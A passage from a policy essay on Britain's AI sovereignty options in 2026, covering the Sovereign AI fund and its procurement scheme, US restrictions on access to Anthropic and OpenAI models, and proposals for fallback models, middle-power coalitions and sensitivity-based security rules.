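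Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the consultancy Valliance, does not think buying British should be the priority. He told IT Brief UK, in *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026), that businesses would gain more from working with American providers, and that sovereignty must not become "a blocker". The same article reports that only about one in six British businesses had adopted AI in its core operations. Nseir has an interest in adoption because his firm advises companies on AI, but a hospital that waits for a British product does lose whatever the American one could have done in the meantime. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports the opposite worry. The council, which advises the prime minister, warned in October that Britain risked becoming merely a high-value customer for other countries' AI.

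The fund's procurement scheme partly answers the Cambridge brief. The scheme's funding has risen to £180 million, and the increase would exactly account for the difference between the two official figures for how much the Budget added to the fund. The government named the first winners on 2 December 2026, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), an automated summary of the official release. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months, with the aim of halving the cost of their output.

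Both contracts address dependence directly, since a customer that can change models easily depends less on any one supplier. Both companies will also do the development in Britain. But the scheme pays only for research, testing and pilots, as Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) explains, and most contracts are worth £1 million to £3 million. A company whose pilot succeeds must still win an ordinary contract before a department uses its product widely. The minister told the Lords in June that the government does not select or exclude suppliers purely by nationality, and international procurement agreements limit how far it could do so outside areas such as defence.

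The sums are small for an anchor customer. If the scheme runs until March 2030, the end date in an early notice, it will spend about £50 million a year. That is about 0.2 per cent of the more than £26 billion the public sector spends on digital technology each year. The contract that NHS England awarded in 2023 to a group led by the American company Palantir, worth up to £330 million, is nearly twice the size of the whole scheme.

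Changing how departments spend their existing budgets could therefore matter more than enlarging the scheme. Darling cites a Harvard Business School study that associated France's preference for open-source software in public procurement with a 9 to 18 per cent annual rise in technology start-ups, though this does not prove that the policy caused the growth. The French rule was based on the type of software rather than the supplier's nationality, which would make it easier to defend under trade rules than a preference for British companies.

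### The Strategic AI Capability label

In November 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a "Strategic AI Capability" label. Companies with the label would get faster access to funding, compute and contracts in return for committing to keep key capabilities in Britain. The proposal would close the gap that Darling found, and at the right time, because a start-up is more likely to accept restrictions when it needs help than when it has an offer from a buyer. If the label also shortened the route from a pilot to a full contract, it would address the weakest part of the procurement scheme.

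Much depends on what counts as keeping a capability. A rule requiring staff to work in Britain would have allowed Google to buy DeepMind, and Britain would have kept the laboratory without gaining control over its models. If the rule had instead required British ownership, it would have prevented the sale, and somebody in Britain would have had to cover DeepMind's losses. A possible compromise is a licence for the government to use the technology. When officials first described the procurement scheme, they expected the government to keep rights to use what it had paid for, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. Such rights could survive a takeover, although they would not oblige the new owner to keep improving the product.

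Penalties would need to be large to deter sales. The maximum compute award, a million GPU-hours, would cost roughly £2 million at an illustrative $2.50 an hour. A company that had received that and a £3 million contract could repay both with about 0.5% of the proceeds of a £1 billion sale. Stricter terms would deter more sales, but they would also deter applicants, starting with the companies that have the best offers from private investors. The government could end up giving its label to companies that nobody was trying to buy. It would also have to decide which capabilities are strategic, and every company that wanted quicker contracts would have a reason to lobby for its own capabilities to be included.

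## What can AI sovereignty realistically mean for Britain?

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The stated reason was to secure American systems before partners received the models, but an administration official also said it was "because they're American companies".

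AISI has no legal right to see unreleased models and relies on developers to volunteer them. This arrangement had served Britain well. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws, and AISI tested and confirmed the claim. In September, Anthropic offered early access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations, which left AISI out. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Without early access, AISI cannot report dangerous flaws in time for the developer to fix them before launch, and the people who defend British networks get less warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

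The White House withdrew and restored Britain's access to American models informally. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American developers could again share models before release without falling out with the administration. Neither report describes a lasting guarantee. The two governments still disagree about regulation, since Burnham wants common international safety standards and Donald Trump would largely leave developers to police themselves.

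An earlier restriction had affected ordinary customers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. IPPR, a London think tank, is almost certainly referring to this episode when it mentions a previous American restriction on the most advanced AI in its November 2026 report, *Locked in*.

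PoliticsHome had asked whether American technology companies could act independently of their government if it told them to cut Britain off. In June Anthropic publicly objected to a government order but obeyed it the same day. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this did not protect British access. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

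The two episodes need different remedies. A British model might have replaced the product that customers lost in June, but building British models would not have restored AISI's chance to examine American ones, which it lost in September.

### Managed dependence

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, published in January 2026 before either restriction, advised governments to accept a good deal of dependence and manage it. It treats sovereignty as a matter of agency and choice, because it considers full self-sufficiency impossible for any country. Governments want control over technology, access to the best of it, and consistency between their policies, but the paper argues that no government can maximise all three. It therefore recommends that they decide, for each layer of the AI supply chain, what to control, what to steer and where to depend on others.

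In Britain, chips belong mostly in the last group. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and Britain has no prospect of replacing those factories. Britain can exert a little influence through chip design. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* told ministers to specialise, since Britain is unlikely ever to catch the leaders across the whole industry. Even a successful British designer would probably have its chips made abroad.

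Data centres are easier to divide, because the government could control enough capacity to keep hospitals, defence and core administration running, and rent the rest. In July, Chatham House similarly recommended enough domestic capacity for critical "inference", which means running trained models. But a data centre in Britain isn't necessarily under British control, because an American company has to obey American orders wherever its buildings are. The Tony Blair Institute also warns that foreign suppliers now sell "sovereignty as a service", local packages that look independent but increase reliance on the supplier.

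Britain would rely on American companies' models for the hardest work and control smaller models adapted from open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) therefore proposed a national open-source laboratory. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model, according to the foreword to another Tony Blair Institute report. Britain can control the application layer most fully, because ministers decide what the NHS buys, which data it shares and whether its software must work with more than one model.

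The June shutdown lasted 18 days, or about 5 per cent of a year. A service that used the best model for the rest of the year could still do better overall than one that had avoided American AI altogether, provided it could manage without the model during the shutdown. This is a good argument for managed dependence, but it also shows how much the policy relies on a fallback, which the Tony Blair Institute recommends for critical services.

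Its first recommendation, secure access to frontier models, is harder to deliver. The institute suggests that governments combine their demand, because suppliers will favour large and well-organised customers. That may get Britain better terms from Anthropic, but the June order did not exempt favoured customers. A deal with Washington would require concessions. The United Arab Emirates obtained American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

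Under this policy, the Sovereign AI fund would buy Britain assets to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests that companies such as Fractile and OLIX could give Britain something to offer the United States. £500 million is a reasonable sum for early investments in a few specialist companies. It is less clear that these investments produce leverage, because the fund's small stakes don't let ministers decide what the companies sell or to whom. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge presents the investment in Isomorphic Labs as a way to build Britain's advantage in drug design. It may do that, but a company that began as an Alphabet subsidiary is a poor bargaining chip with the United States.

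### A tested fallback

The CETaS roadmap of November 2026, which also proposed the Strategic AI Capability label, outlines a possible fallback. Britain would build a medium-sized open-weight model, with a first version in late 2027, and critical sectors would have two AI suppliers. CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, whose head, George Williamson, argued in October that Britain needed its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026).

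A second supplier, even an American one, would have helped in June because the order covered two models from one company. It might not help next time, because the September request went to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chatham House also reported temporary limits on OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Having two American suppliers protects a hospital against a technical failure or a sudden price rise, but one of the two must be able to keep working without American permission to protect it against US government restrictions.

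Whether the British model would be good enough depends on the job. A medium-sized model would probably trail even the best open-weight models, which are themselves some months behind the frontier. Liz Kendall claimed in April that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. If that figure refers to the length of task a model can complete, as such figures often do, a model one year behind could handle tasks only an eighth as long. Programmers who had handed whole projects to AI agents would notice the difference immediately.

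A system that summarises patient records is different, because the task stays much the same from year to year. The fallback only has to match the model the hospital used when it designed the service, and a decent model from late 2027 could probably do so. Cyber defence is the hardest case, because attackers would keep improving their tools during a cut-off while British defenders fell back on an older model.

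Britain could already get much of this protection by downloading somebody else's model, since no government can remotely withdraw a copy running on a British machine. But Chatham House has cautioned that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's can still be a form of dependence. A British model would have a known origin, and people in the country would know how to repair and update it.

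Departments would also have to rehearse the switch, because instructions and safety checks written for one model often work badly with another. They would need enough chips too. If the model used 30 billion parameters for each fragment of text, at about two operations per parameter, each fragment would take 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. An H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, enough to process about 1,700 fragments. Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 chips could therefore process about 780 billion fragments a day, or around 130,000 for each of Britain's roughly six million public employees. That is plenty for questions and summaries, but too little for everyone to run agents all day, and using the whole machine this way would stop all research on it.

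The fund could afford to train such a model. A 100-billion-parameter model that takes four million GPU-hours to train would cost roughly £8 million at $2.50 an hour. If experiments and other research raised the bill tenfold, as they did for OpenAI in 2024, compute for the British model would cost £80 million, excluding salaries and data. Four yearly versions would cost £320 million, more than half of the original fund.

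£500 million is a sensible sum for this purpose, but buying shares is the wrong way to spend it. A minority stake in a developer does not guarantee a new version of its model next year, but a long purchase contract might. The University of Bristol presents Cosine's Lumen Sovereign as the British answer to the Fable 5 shutdown. Lumen Sovereign could be part of a fallback, but it is a coding model, and a hospital would need a broader one.

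### Pooling with other middle powers

A fallback limits the damage from a cut-off but gives Washington little reason to avoid one. IPPR thinks chokepoints, things that other countries need and cannot easily replace, could provide that reason. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even after ambitious reform, but that it might become indispensable together with other middle powers, countries with real AI strengths but far fewer resources than the United States or China. It therefore recommends that Britain work with them to manage its dependence on American frontier models.

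Kendall had set out a more hopeful version on 28 April, twelve days after the fund's launch, in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence and increasing resilience in national priorities. She said Britain would gain leverage by becoming "a keystone in the global tech architecture". She also wanted to back more British companies, invest with allies in parts of the supply chain where they share an advantage, and work with them on AI security.

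Kendall's main example was chips. She calculated that Britain would earn $50 billion if it won 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar market. That would be a remarkable commercial success, but it would not give Britain a chokepoint, because customers could buy from the companies with the other 95 per cent. IPPR's doubts seem better founded than Kendall's confidence here, unless a British company makes a part that nobody else can.

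Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes four approaches: specialising, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several places. Chatham House recommends that countries that specialise focus on one or two areas and trade those strengths for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. The Sovereign AI fund began with five fields and has since added robots and factory systems, so it covers more areas than Chatham House recommends.

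Pooling resources appeals to countries that cannot pay for everything themselves. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* identifies lack of scale as the constraint Britain and Canada share. Chatham House suggests starting inside existing alliances, with common cloud standards across NATO that would let members combine orders and change suppliers more easily. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) also recommends using Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build "coalitions of the willing".

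The coalition does not exist yet, and the United States leads a rival one. Brookings describes this initiative, Pax Silica, as covering AI supply chains, with 24 signatories including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. France at first objected, but the EU joined in late June 2026, only weeks after European customers lost access to Fable 5. Brookings concludes that middle powers still align with Washington by default because they have not built a framework of their own.

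Allies also compete with one another. Turobov (2025), writing for the Bennett School, wanted Britain to reserve a rising share of public AI purchases for domestic companies and to lead a middle-power coalition on standards. If every member reserved contracts like this, their companies would struggle to sell to one another's governments. A chokepoint is also useful only if the country that controls it is willing to use it. The Dutch government would have to risk ASML's sales and American retaliation to restore British hospitals' access to a model.

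Britain has the most to offer in AI security. Kendall pointed out that Britain chairs the international network of AI security institutes, and Chatham House wrote in July that AISI gives the country a standing "that capital cannot buy". Two months later, a request from the White House interrupted AISI's work. AISI can still share methods and train other countries' testers, but its early knowledge of frontier models depends on American consent.

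Existing joint projects are small. The one Kendall put a figure on, a quantum technology project with Germany, is worth £6 million. By November she was complaining in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that AI had not been a top priority for the government.

£500 million would be a respectable British contribution to a pooled international fund. If ten countries each put in as much, they would have about $6.7 billion, which is two months of Anthropic's compute spending. That is too little for a shared frontier laboratory on the American scale, but it could pay for open models and specialised chip technology that all the members could use. However, the Sovereign AI fund invests in UK companies, so ministers would have to widen its remit or create a joint fund beside it, and accept that some of the money would support jobs in Toronto or Paris.

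### Rules for sensitive systems

Sovereignty may be the wrong starting point. In *Sovereignty by design*, a July paper for the think tank Re:State, Feeney (2026) points out that the term has no agreed definition and that arguments about it are often incoherent. He considers full British control and complete reliance on foreign technology equally unrealistic. He proposes instead that the government set security and privacy requirements for each system according to its sensitivity, whatever the supplier's nationality.

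A tool that drafts museum captions might face almost no requirements under such a scheme. A system that helps run the electricity grid might have to work without an outside connection, keep its data in Britain and pass a yearly test in which engineers switch off its main model. Only companies that met those conditions could win the contract, whether they were British or American. Many British products would fail because they rely on American models and would stop working if Washington withdrew those models. The proposal would direct money to actual weaknesses, and departments would not pay extra for a British supplier that left them just as exposed.

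In practice the rules could not ignore nationality completely. If officials ask whether a foreign government could switch a system off, every closed American model would fail at the highest level of sensitivity, and the rules alone would not produce a replacement. Regulators would have to track which services share a supplier as well as how sensitive each system is. Hundreds of services may each be too minor to need a fallback, but if they all use the same model, losing it would stop them all at once.

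Feeney also wants planning reforms to make it easier for private companies to build data centres. These reforms would cost the fund nothing. His approach leaves the fund with a modest role in security. It could help small companies pay for the testing needed to meet the highest requirements, and its procurement scheme already supports work on switching between models and on the security of AI agents. These tasks need perhaps tens of millions of pounds. The government would have to justify the rest of the £500 million as ordinary industrial policy, by the returns on the fund's shares and the growth of the companies it backs.
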